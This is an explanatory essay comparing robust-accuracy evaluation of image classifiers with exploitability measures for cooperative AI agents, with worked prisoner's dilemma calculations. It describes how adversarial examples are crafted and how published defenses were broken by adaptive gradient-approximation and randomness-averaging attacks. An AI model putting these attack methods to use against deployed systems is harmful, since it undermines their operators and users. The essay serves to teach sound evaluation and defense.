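# Lessons for measuring AI cooperation from clean and robust accuracy in adversarial machine learning

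## What the two pairs of measurements are

Adversarial machine learning studies how models behave when someone chooses their inputs to make them fail. Much of the work concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Researchers usually measure both how often a classifier is right on ordinary pictures and how often it is still right when an attacker may alter them. Research on cooperation between AI agents has a similar pair of measurements: how well an agent does with partners who are willing to cooperate, and how much a selfish partner can gain by exploiting it.

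### Adversarial examples

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for test images altered too slightly for people to see but enough to change a neural network's answer. The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which altered a photograph of a panda to fool an image classifier called GoogLeNet. The network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to *Adversarial Examples* (2018). *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that the change was smaller than 1/255 of the range a pixel value can take, so an ordinary 8-bit image file could not store it. An input is adversarial if someone designed it to cause a mistake, whether or not people can see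 the change.

To find the change, Goodfellow and colleagues computed whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error, then moved every value by the same tiny amount in that direction. They explain the size of the effect using a classifier that multiplies each of *n* inputs by a weight of average size *m* and adds up the results. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by ε*mn*. The change in the total grows with the number of inputs, while the change to each input stays at ε. Random noise of the same size has almost no such effect because the changes it makes to the total tend to cancel. Finding an adversarial example therefore requires a search, since a test with random disturbances will mostly miss it.

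### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the threat model

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every modification the attacker may make. For a classifier *f*, an input *x* with true label *y* counts towards robust accuracy only if *f*(*x* + δ) = *y* for every change δ in an allowed set Δ. Because Δ includes making no change, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

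A threat model specifies what an attacker may know and change, and what resources they may use. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a shared leaderboard of robust classifiers, assumes an attacker who knows the model completely. The most common rule lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to a fixed amount. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, that amount is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale used for each pixel's red, green and blue values. Under this rule, a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% against a standard set of four attacks. The network classified about 2,000 of the 10,000 test pictures correctly when they were unaltered but incorrectly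 under attack.

The attacker's changes are limited because the score compares the classifier's answer with the original label. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the cat with a ship, and a classifier that correctly answered "ship" would be marked wrong. Croce and colleagues use limits from earlier work, chosen so that the true label should stay the same for every picture the attacker is allowed to produce.

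Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance between each CIFAR-10 picture and the nearest training picture of a different class. They defined distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value. The smallest distance they found was 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 54 of the 255 steps. The attack limit was 0.031, so a picture altered within that limit is still much closer to its own class than to any other, and a rule that assigned every picture to the nearest class would classify all of these correctly. They conclude that a classifier can in principle be both accurate and robust, and that current training methods fall short of this.

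An attack within the limit can still change a picture so much that its label no longer fits. Three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' team and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that fooled the team's network. The team accepted a picture as valid if at least two of the four were right, or if one human was right with high confidence. By that standard, 727 pictures no longer fitted their label, and leaving them out raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The study was small and used in-house raters, so I would not rely on the exact count. The result does not contradict the distances that Yang and colleagues measured between photographs in the dataset, because an attack can produce a picture that resembles another class without resembling any photograph in that class.

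*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes the opposite fault on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Some changes within the size limit change which digit people see, but a robust network keeps its original answer. More robust networks matched the human labellers' answers less often on these images.

### Why both fields work with bounds

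Nobody can try every allowed change. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, three for each of its 32 × 32 pixels, and moving a value up or down by as many as eight steps gives it up to 17 settings. That makes up to 17^3,072 versions of one picture, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. There are better methods than trying them all, but *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) notes that verifying the robustness of a network built from ReLUs, a very common building block, is in general NP-complete. For problems of that kind, no known method stays fast as the network grows.

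Researchers bound robust accuracy from above and below. An attack searches for a harmful change to each picture and removes the picture from the score if it finds one. If it finds none, the picture stays in, although a better attack might have succeeded. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) notes that a failed attack does not guarantee that the model is safe at that size of change. The accuracy that remains after an attack is therefore an upper bound. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no allowed change to a picture can alter the model's answer. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) explains that most certification methods gain speed by overestimating how far the network's outputs can move, so they fail to certify many inputs that are in fact robust. The share of pictures with a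 certificate is therefore a lower bound.

The gap between the bounds depends heavily on the network. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network with certification in mind. It scored 53.69% clean, 36.69% under attack and 35.84% certified, so its robust accuracy is known to within a percentage point. A second network, trained only against attacks, scored 73.55% clean and 41.99% under attack. Its certified accuracy was about zero, as the verifier proved nothing about any of the first ten pictures within its limit of 1,000 seconds. The second network may well be more robust than the first, but the only evidence is that one set of attacks failed on it more often.

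### Cooperativeness and exploitability

The simplest setting for the other pair of measurements is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. When the same players play several rounds, each can react to the other's earlier choices, which can make cooperation worthwhile.

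Cooperativeness is how far an agent reaches mutually beneficial outcomes with partners willing to do the same. It can be measured in self-play, where an agent meets copies of itself, or in cross-play, where it meets agents built by other people or produced by a separate training run. The results can differ greatly. For example, an agent that opens with an odd sequence of moves and cooperates only with partners who open the same way would look almost perfectly cooperative in self-play but would cooperate with hardly any other agents.

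An exploiter is a partner that seeks its own payoff at the agent's expense. The best response to a fixed agent is the strategy that earns the most against it. If the agent always cooperates, the best response is to defect every time. The exploiter then earns 5 points a round instead of the 3 it would get by copying the agent, a gain of 2. The agent drops from 3 points to 0, a loss of 3. In games like this one, exploitability is the largest gain any exploiter could make. It cannot be negative, because an exploiter can always copy the agent.

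*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) uses "exploitability" in a narrower sense, for two-player zero-sum games such as poker and chess. In these games one player's winnings are the other's losses, and exploitability measures how far an agent's result against an opponent playing a best response falls short of what perfect play would secure. In the prisoner's dilemma the gain and the loss differ, as the 2 and the 3 show, so a report has to state which one it gives.

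Finding an exact best response in a large game is as hard as finding a worst-case input change for a large network. It requires searching the whole tree of possible moves, which Timbers and colleagues estimate is barely feasible for a form of poker with 10^14 decision points and out of the question for one with 10^160. Evaluators instead try a limited set of exploiters and report the most successful. A better exploiter might have earned more, so the result is a lower bound on exploitability. The corresponding result for robust accuracy is an upper bound, because high robust accuracy is good and high exploitability is bad. In both fields, a weak test makes the system look better than it is.

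Timbers and colleagues measured how far two exploiters fell short of the most that could be won from an agent. They tested the exploiters against deliberately poor agents in a simplified two-player poker, where they could calculate that maximum exactly. One exploiter used a short search with a poker rule of thumb, and the other learned by training against the agent. Results are in big blinds (the larger of poker's two forced bets) per game, summed over the two seats. Against an agent that moved at random, the search exploiter won 5.69 and the trained exploiter won 8.71, out of a maximum of 8.80. Against an agent that always called, the search exploiter did better, winning 2.31 to the trained exploiter's 1.61, out of a maximum of 2.33. An evaluator who used only one of the exploiters would have understated one agent's exploitability by about a third.

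Strong opponents that don't target the agent's weaknesses do even worse. In Leduc poker, a much smaller game, a program that plays close to the theoretical optimum beat a learned agent by an average of 0.72 a game. A best response would have won about 2.4, averaged over the two seats.

### Why one number is not enough

Training for robustness tends to lower clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports clean accuracies of 82 to 94% and robust accuracies of 27 to 64% for robust CIFAR-10 networks. Where it could compare a robust network directly with an ordinary one of the same design, the robust network was 4.8 to 7.8 points less accurate on clean pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 73.71%, so 64% is not the limit of the field. Clean accuracy alone can also be badly misleading. Melis and colleagues trained one network to imitate a robust network's answers on unaltered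 pictures only. The imitator had higher clean accuracy than the original (81.32% against 78.95%), but its accuracy under attack was only 0.52%, compared with 42.48% for the original.

A classifier that answers "cat" for every picture scores 10% clean accuracy on ten classes of equal size. No attack can change its answer, so its robust accuracy is also 10% and the gap is zero. Ranking by the gap would put this useless classifier ahead of the network with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, and ranking by robust accuracy alone would put it ahead of the imitator.

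The nearest equivalent to a constant classifier is an agent that always defects. An opponent does best against it by also defecting, which earns 1 point a round. A copy of the agent would earn the same, so its exploitability is exactly zero, even though it never cooperates. This agent is a harder case than the constant classifier, which still has poor robust accuracy because that measure counts correct answers. Exploitability does not count cooperation, so the agent that always defects gets the best possible score.

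Exploitability can also be uninformative when it is high. Timbers and colleagues observe that a chess program that always resigns and a strong one with a single losing line of play are both maximally exploitable. They suggest looking at how much training an exploiter needs before it wins, which makes the attacker's budget part of the measurement again.

In the table, "close" marks pairs whose definitions have the same logical form.

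| Image classifiers | Agents | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Cooperativeness | Approximate: cooperation has no correct label, and the score depends on the choice of partners |
| Robust accuracy | Exploitability | Approximate: high is good for one and bad for the other, and only robust accuracy penalises a useless system |
| Size limit on changes | Rules of the game | Approximate: the rules restrict an exploiter's moves, but there is no true label to preserve |
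| Most harmful allowed change | Best response | Approximate: an attacker wants errors, while an exploiter wants its own payoff |
| Attack: upper bound on robust accuracy | Finite set of exploiters: lower bound on exploitability | Close, in reverse |
| Certificate: lower bound on robust accuracy | Proof that no partner can gain more than a stated amount: upper bound on exploitability | Close, in reverse |
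| Classifier with one constant answer | Agent that always defects | Approximate: the classifier scores 10% robust, while the agent has the best possible exploitability |

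## Exact calculations in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma

A ten-round prisoner's dilemma is small enough that an agent's exploitability can be calculated exactly by hand. The totals below follow from the payoffs alone and do not come from a published study. As before, each player scores 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. Both players know that the game lasts ten rounds.

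The comparison needs only four agents. "Always cooperate" and "always defect" ignore what their partner does. Tit-for-tat, which won both of Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, cooperates in round one and then repeats its partner's previous move. The "first-round tester" also cooperates in round one. If its partner defected in that round, it defects for the rest of the game. Otherwise, it cooperates to the end, whatever its partner does.

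| Agent | Agent's total with its own copy | Total for a partner that always defects | Total for the best exploiter | Exploiter's gain | Agent's loss to that exploiter | Agent's lowest total against any partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Always defect | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 14 | 32 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| First-round tester | 30 | 14 | 48 | 18 | 27 | 3 |

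Three of the agents open with cooperation and never see a defection when they play a copy of themselves, so each earns 10 × 3 = 30 points. A partner that always defects earns 5 points a round against the agent that always cooperates. Against tit-for-tat or the tester, it earns 5 points once and 1 point in each of the nine remaining rounds, for a total of 14. The gain is the best exploiter's total minus the self-play total, which for tit-for-tat is 32 − 30 = 2.

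### Working backward to the best response

Calculating the 32 in the table takes some work, because defecting against tit-for-tat gains the exploiter points in the current round but loses some in the next. The usual method is to work backward from the last round. The exploiter's best move depends only on how many rounds remain and on tit-for-tat's next move, which copies the exploiter's last one.

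With one round left, the exploiter should defect because tit-for-tat has no later round in which to punish it. It earns 5 if tit-for-tat is about to cooperate and 1 if it is about to defect. With two rounds left and tit-for-tat about to cooperate, the exploiter should cooperate, because earning 3 now and 5 in the last round gives 8, while defecting earns 5 and then 1, which gives 6. If tit-for-tat is about to defect, the exploiter should also cooperate, earning 0 now but restoring cooperation so that it can earn 5 in the last round. Repeating this comparison for each earlier round gives these values.

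| Rounds left | Most the exploiter can still earn if tit-for-tat is about to cooperate | Most it can still earn if tit-for-tat is about to defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 |
| 4 | 14 | 11 |
| 10 | 32 | 29 |

With three or more rounds left, defecting against a cooperating tit-for-tat earns 1 point less than cooperating. The best response is therefore to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last. It earns 27 + 5 = 32 points, and tit-for-tat earns 27.

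An exploiter that defects against the tester in round one finishes with 14. If it cooperates in round one instead, it earns 3 and disables the tester's only defence, then earns 45 by defecting in the remaining nine rounds. The exploiter finishes with 48 and the tester with 3.

### Tests that cannot tell two agents apart

Tit-for-tat and the tester score the same total in self-play and the same total against a partner that always defects. They also cooperate in every round with each other and with the agent that always cooperates. An evaluator who ran only these matches would report that the two agents are equally cooperative and equally resistant to exploitation, although an exploiter can gain nine times as much from one as from the other.

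Testing with more partners does not necessarily reveal how exploitable the tester is. The best exploiter of tit-for-tat, which defects only in round ten, earns 32 against both tit-for-tat and the tester. Using it on the tester is like reusing an attack designed for a different classifier, and it gives an exploitability estimate of 2 instead of 18. A partner that flips a fair coin each round earns an average of 24.25 against either agent, and each agent earns an average of 21.75 against it. An exploiter designed with knowledge of the tester's rule reveals the full 18 at once.

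The weakness is easy to find, though. An exploiter facing either agent has only 2^10 = 1,024 possible sequences of moves, and 502 of them earn more than 32 against the tester, while none do against tit-for-tat. An evaluator who tried a few dozen random sequences and reported the highest total would almost certainly notice the difference. Averaging the same totals would hide it, for the same reason that the coin-flipping partner does.

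Researchers use a partner that always defects to test whether an agent can be exploited. *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained a learning agent against such a partner in the Coin Game, where players collect coins on a grid. The agent learned to defect too, and the paper concludes that it is resistant to exploitation. This result shows that the agent can learn to respond to constant defection, but not what a partner could gain by cooperating for a while before defecting.

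*Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) sets three aims for an agent: to cooperate with pure cooperators, to avoid exploitation by pure defectors, and to give everyone else a reason to cooperate. The tester meets the first two but fails the third, since anyone who knows its rule does best by defecting from round two. The third aim depends on a partner's best response, so tests with pure cooperators and pure defectors cannot show whether an agent meets it. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a robust agent as one that stops cooperating when it has evidence that the other is uncooperative. The tester also fails this standard, because it ignores all evidence after round one.

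### The exploiter's gain and the agent's loss

So far the example supports the comparison with classifiers, because a fixed test can miss what a test designed for the system finds. The comparison is weaker for defining the worst attack. An attacker who wants a classifier to make mistakes succeeds exactly when the classifier fails, so ranking attacks by the attacker's success gives the same order as ranking them by the harm to the classifier. In the prisoner's dilemma, ranking attacks by the attacker's payoff can give a different order from ranking them by the target's loss. Here are three partners for tit-for-tat.

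| Partner of tit-for-tat | Partner's total | Partner's gain | Tit-for-tat's total | Tit-for-tat's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Defects only in round ten | 32 | 2 | 27 | 3 |
| Always defects | 14 | −16 | 9 | 21 |

A partner that always defects harms tit-for-tat the most, leaving it with 9 points. No partner can push its score lower, because the only way to make it cooperate again is to cooperate while it is defecting, which gives it 5 points. But the partner that always defects also earns 16 points less than it would by playing tit-for-tat, so a partner trying to earn a high total would not play this way.

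Whether a report should include the loss of 21 depends on the threat model. If the agent will meet partners that pursue their own payoff, the relevant gain is 2 and the corresponding loss is 3. If some partners may want to do damage at their own expense, the relevant loss is 21, and the agent's lowest total matters more than anyone's gain. Planning for the lowest total is natural in zero-sum games, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out, in discussing a related game, that this rule makes less sense when a rational opponent may be quite happy to see the other player do well.

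### Definitions of exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game this choice does not arise, because the partner that earns the most also hurts the agent the most. The value of the game is the average result that perfect play secures. Timbers and colleagues average an agent's shortfall from that value over the two seats. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe the same quantity as what a best response earns above the value of the game. Both descriptions measure how far the agent is from perfect play.

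Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, use a definition that also covers general-sum games, in which the players' payoffs need not cancel out. They begin with each player's regret, which is the most that player could gain by changing its own strategy while everyone else's stays fixed:

*R*ᵢ = (the most player *i* could earn against the others' strategies) − (what player *i* earns now)

Exploitability is the sum of all the players' regrets. It is zero exactly when no player could gain by switching strategies, a situation called a Nash equilibrium. It measures how far a group of strategies is from equilibrium, so it describes the group rather than any one agent.

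When an agent plays its own copy, the two players' regrets are equal, and each is the exploiter's gain. For tit-for-tat that gain is 2, so the regrets sum to 4. Timbers and colleagues divide the sum by the number of players, which would give 2 again. Two papers can therefore report "exploitability" figures that differ by a factor of two for the same pair of players.

The sum is harder to interpret as a safety measure when the players differ. Suppose tit-for-tat plays an agent that always cooperates, and both earn 30. The unconditional cooperator could gain 2 by defecting in the last round, and tit-for-tat could gain 20 by defecting in every round. The sum is 22, mostly because tit-for-tat doesn't exploit a partner that never retaliates. Including that forgone gain makes sense for computing an equilibrium, but in a report on cooperation it would count restraint as a fault.

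Applying the zero-sum formulas here unchanged also gives odd results. Any player can guarantee itself 10 points by always defecting, and a partner that always defects can prevent it from scoring more, so 10 takes the place of the game's value.

| Measure | What it answers | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | First-round tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiter's gain | How much more can a selfish partner earn than by playing as the agent does? | 20 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
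| Sum of regrets when the agent meets its copy | How far is this pair from equilibrium? | 40 | 0 | 4 | 36 |
| Guaranteed 10 minus the agent's lowest total | How much of its guaranteed payoff does the agent put at risk? | 10 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Best response's total minus 10 | How much more can a partner earn than an opponent could hold it to? | 40 | 0 | 22 | 38 |

In a zero-sum game the last two rows would be identical, but here they are 1 and 22 for tit-for-tat. The 22 is high because that measure counts all the points a partner earns through mutual cooperation as if the partner had taken them from the agent. The 1 is low because that measure compares tit-for-tat with an agent that never cooperates. All four measures rank the agents in the same order here, but a reader couldn't tell from the 22 alone that the exploiter's real advantage was 2 points.

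In games with more than two players, the evaluator also has to decide whose gain to count. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), for instance, evaluates two exploiters together by the advantage of the less successful one.

### Cooperation when the end is uncertain

Tit-for-tat's remaining weakness comes from the known last round. If its designer makes it defect in round ten, copies playing each other earn 28 each, while the best exploiter defects from round nine and earns 30. Making it defect in round nine as well lowers these totals to 26 and 28. The exploiter's gain stays at 2 as defection starts earlier, even against an agent that cooperates only in round one, whose copies earn 12 each. The gain reaches 0 only when the agent never cooperates.

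No deterministic agent that ever cooperates with its copy can be less exploitable than tit-for-tat, which also earns the highest possible total in self-play. Copies of a deterministic agent always make the same moves as each other, so if they ever cooperate, there is a last round in which both do. An exploiter can copy the agent's moves until that round, then defect from that round on. It earns 5 points instead of 3 in that round and at least 1 in each later round, when the copies would earn 1 each, so it gains at least 2 points overall.

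The argument that rational players should defect throughout a game of known length is called backward induction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it assumes that each player is certain the other is rational, and stays certain even after the other has cooperated many times, contrary to the theory's prediction. In long games, however, people mostly cooperate until the final few rounds. One response is to use an epsilon equilibrium, which ignores gains below some small threshold. The exploiter's gain against tit-for-tat is 2 points whether the game has ten rounds or a thousand, so the gain per round falls from 0.2 points to 0.002.

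The gap disappears if nobody knows which round is the last. Suppose that after every round there is a 90% chance of another. The game still lasts ten rounds on average, and the expected totals for self-play and for the always-defecting partner are the same as in the first table. The best exploiter of the tester still averages 48, because 3 + 0.9 × 50 = 48. Only tit-for-tat's entry changes. Always defecting against it earns 14, and alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5/(1 − 0.9²), or about 26.3. Cooperating throughout earns 30, and no other strategy does better, so the exploiter's gain falls from 2 to 0. With these payoffs, the gain is 0 whenever the chance of another round is at least two thirds.

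This is an instance of the folk theorem, which game theorists knew in the 1950s before anyone had published it. Any average payoffs that the players could reach together can result from a Nash equilibrium, provided that each player gets more than it could guarantee alone (here 1 point a round) and the future matters enough to the players. The future can matter because another round is likely or because the players are patient, and the mathematics is nearly the same for both.

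The proof relies on punishment. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. A player that defects first gains 2 points in that round (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). If *p* is the chance of another round, the expected number of later rounds is *p*/(1 − *p*). Defecting no longer raises the player's expected total once that number reaches 1, which happens at *p* = 1/2. An agent can therefore have high cooperativeness and zero exploitability if the end of the game is uncertain and the agent punishes defection whenever it occurs.

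The theorem does not predict cooperation, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, as are pairs that cooperate any given fraction of the time. An exploitability of zero is therefore compatible with every level of cooperation. A limited record of play also reveals little, since even a strict form of equilibrium places virtually no restrictions on what an observer might see over a finite portion of an infinitely repeated game (Rasmusen, 1992).

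Sources also disagree about whether two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) write in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* that they are not, because the best response to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says they are when the future matters enough. The calculation above supports the encyclopedia, because tit-for-tat and always cooperating both earn 30 against tit-for-tat, and an equilibrium requires only that neither player can earn more by switching.

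The pair fails a stricter test called subgame perfection, which requires the strategies to remain best responses after any history, including moves that neither player would normally make. Suppose one tit-for-tat player defects by mistake in the game with a 90% chance of continuing. If the other retaliates, the two take turns defecting, and the retaliator can expect about 26.3 points from then on, compared with 30 if it lets the defection pass. Mistakes also affect how cooperative the players are. The encyclopedia reports that two tit-for-tat players who each make random errors, however rarely, average only 2.25 points a round in a long game, compared with 3 if they never err.

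### What a solved game leaves open about larger ones

If a test misses the tester's weakness in a ten-round game, there is no reason to trust it in a larger one. Finding the weakness is much weaker evidence that the test will work in larger games. Checking all 1,024 sequences is easy, but evaluators of large games have to search for exploiters or train them, and a method that does this well in a small game may not do so in a large one. Timbers and colleagues tried their learned exploiter against a randomly moving agent in Leduc poker, where they knew the exact maximum an exploiter could gain. It achieved 99.6% of that maximum when it stored a separate estimate for every situation, and 86% when a neural network supplied the estimates. Large games have far too many situations to store a separate estimate for each.

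Cooperation is also harder to identify in the games that Lerer and Peysakhovich study than in the prisoner's dilemma, where each move is labelled as cooperation or defection. In their games, cooperating means following a whole course of action, which they define as the one that maximises the players' combined payoff. Their agent estimates how much its partner gained by departing from that course. Once the gains pass a threshold, the agent stops cooperating for long enough to make the departures unprofitable. Their guarantee that a partner then does best by cooperating assumes exact values and no noise, but the agents they build rely on learned estimates.

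They also assume that any two ways of cooperating are compatible and divide the payoff in the same way. Where that fails, two players who both want to cooperate may still disagree about how to do it or how to share the payoff. This problem doesn't arise in the ten-round game, because mutual cooperation takes only one form and gives both players the same payoff.

The weakness in this example is also easy to trigger. The tester becomes vulnerable after a single cooperative move, and half of all random sequences begin with one. If an agent became vulnerable only after one particular opening of twenty moves, a random sequence would produce that opening about once in a million attempts. Tests using self-play and a fixed defector would probably give the same results as before.

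## Re-tests of published defenses

Many published defenses for image classifiers had the same problem as the first-round tester, which looks safe until someone designs an exploiter for it. The original papers reported high robust accuracy, but other researchers then attacked the same defenses and lowered it, often to zero. These re-tests persuaded the field to expect adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs after the defense is finalized and with knowledge of how it works.

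### Nine defenses from 2018

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers who proposed them had all argued that their methods worked against an attacker with full knowledge of the network. The re-test left out two defenses that came with proofs and one that claimed to stop only attackers without access to the network. Each attack stayed within the original paper's threat model, including its limit on how much the attacker could change the pictures.

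Seven of the nine relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

| Defense | Pictures | Limit on changes | Obstacle to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel value | Shattered gradients | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel value | Shattered gradients | 5% |
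| Input transformations | ImageNet | On the overall change | Shattered gradients | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel value | Randomness | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 per pixel value | Randomness | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel value | Vanishing gradients | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | On the overall change | Vanishing gradients | 55% |
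| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel value | None | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 per pixel value | None | 15% |

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and 0.031 is the familiar limit of eight steps out of 255. Adversarial training means training a network on attacked pictures until it classifies them correctly. The papers on thermometer encoding, input transformations and PixelDefend also proposed combining these methods with adversarial training, but the table gives the results for each method alone.

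### Why an attack can fail on a weak classifier

Most attacks on classifiers take many small steps like the one Goodfellow and colleagues used to alter the panda. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps. Each step follows the gradient, which measures, for each pixel value, how fast the network's error would rise if that value rose slightly. If the gradient doesn't point towards a harmful change, the attack stalls, even if many such changes exist within the limit.

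Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, every value above 0.6 and up to 0.7 becomes 1111110000. The slope at 0.68 is zero because a very slight increase leaves the row unchanged, but the attacker may raise the pixel by 0.031, to 0.711, which turns the seventh digit into a one. To find such changes, Athalye and colleagues classified pictures with the real encoding but computed the slopes as if each digit rose gradually. Accuracy was 50% under the attack used in the original defense paper, and the new attack reduced it to 0%.

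The same paper had reported 80% accuracy under attack for thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training. The new attack cut this to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieves alone. The combined network was trained only on images from the weak attack, so it never learned to resist a strong one.

Randomness makes a defense hard to test for a different reason. One defense resizes each picture and pads its edges at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one size and position may not help with the next. The original paper reported 32.8% accuracy under an attack that used a small set of fixed patterns, counting only pictures that the network had originally classified correctly. It dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random patterns at every step, and accuracy fell to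 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

PixelDefend cleans each picture through a long chain of computations. The slope through such a chain is a product of many factors, so it can shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large. If each of 100 steps halved the effect of a small change, the slope would be about 10^−30. Athalye and colleagues ran the cleaning as normal but computed the slopes as if it left the picture unchanged. Their attack reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9%.

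Defense-GAN, the one defense that "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" broke only partially, also cleans pictures. The paper reports adversarial pictures that a perfect version of the cleaning step would leave unchanged, which would reduce the defense's accuracy to 0%. The real step is imperfect and disturbs these pictures, so the paper's best attack succeeded only 45% of the time. Part of the remaining 55% accuracy therefore comes from a flaw in the defense.

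The re-tests could not lower the accuracies claimed for the two forms of adversarial training. This is good evidence for both defenses, but the accuracies that remain are still upper bounds, because a single untried attack could lower them.

An exploiter that learns by playing can stall for a similar reason, since it learns from differences in its payoffs. If the agent's weakness appears only after a specific sequence of twenty opening moves, the first nineteen earn the exploiter no extra reward, so it gets no signal that it is getting close.

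### The 2019 guidelines

The following year, several of the people who had built and broken defenses wrote down how to test one. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a long checklist of common mistakes. Its main reporting rules are these:

- State the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and assume that the attacker knows how the defense works.
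- Report clean accuracy as well. If the defense may refuse to classify a picture, show how its refusals affect clean accuracy.
- Attack the complete defense with attacks adapted to it, and describe each attack with its settings, such as the number of steps.
- Show that the attack had finished improving, for example by doubling the number of steps and finding no further successes.
- Plot the attack's success against the size of the allowed change, far enough to reach 100%.
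- Score each picture by the most successful attack on that picture.
- Compare the defense with earlier ones at the accuracies that re-tests left them. If a paper claimed 99% and a later attack reduced it to 80%, the number to cite is 80%.
- Release the code and the trained network used in the evaluation.

Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Fresh random numbers qualify, provided the attacker knows their distribution. The defense's design has to be public, as cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century. By this standard, a tester can't count an exploiter's ignorance of the AI's rule as protection.

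They describe the checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient. A useless defense could probably satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defenses of the time did not. They included each item because it would have exposed a flaw in some evaluation they knew of, so the list is more useful for finding mistakes than for certifying that there are none.

Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to limit an attacker to fewer than several thousand steps, because a defense that takes ten seconds to break instead of one is no more robust. Timbers and colleagues' suggestion of measuring how much training an exploiter needs is still compatible with this rule if the report gives the exploiter's gain at several training budgets and makes no claim of safety based on a small one. An attacker can run a copied classifier as often as it likes, but an exploiter may have to learn from real games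 in which it can lose something. In that case, the threat model should include a limit on the number of games.

### Thirteen defenses that had faced adaptive attacks

By 2020 most researchers who proposed defenses were trying to follow this advice. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share who tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by the time they wrote. They picked thirteen recent defenses from three leading conferences and got past all of them. The table covers six for which they give both the claimed accuracy and the accuracy left after their attacks, on CIFAR-10 at the same attack size.

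| Defense | Accuracy reported by its authors | Accuracy left after the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | About 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | About 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | 55% | 37% |

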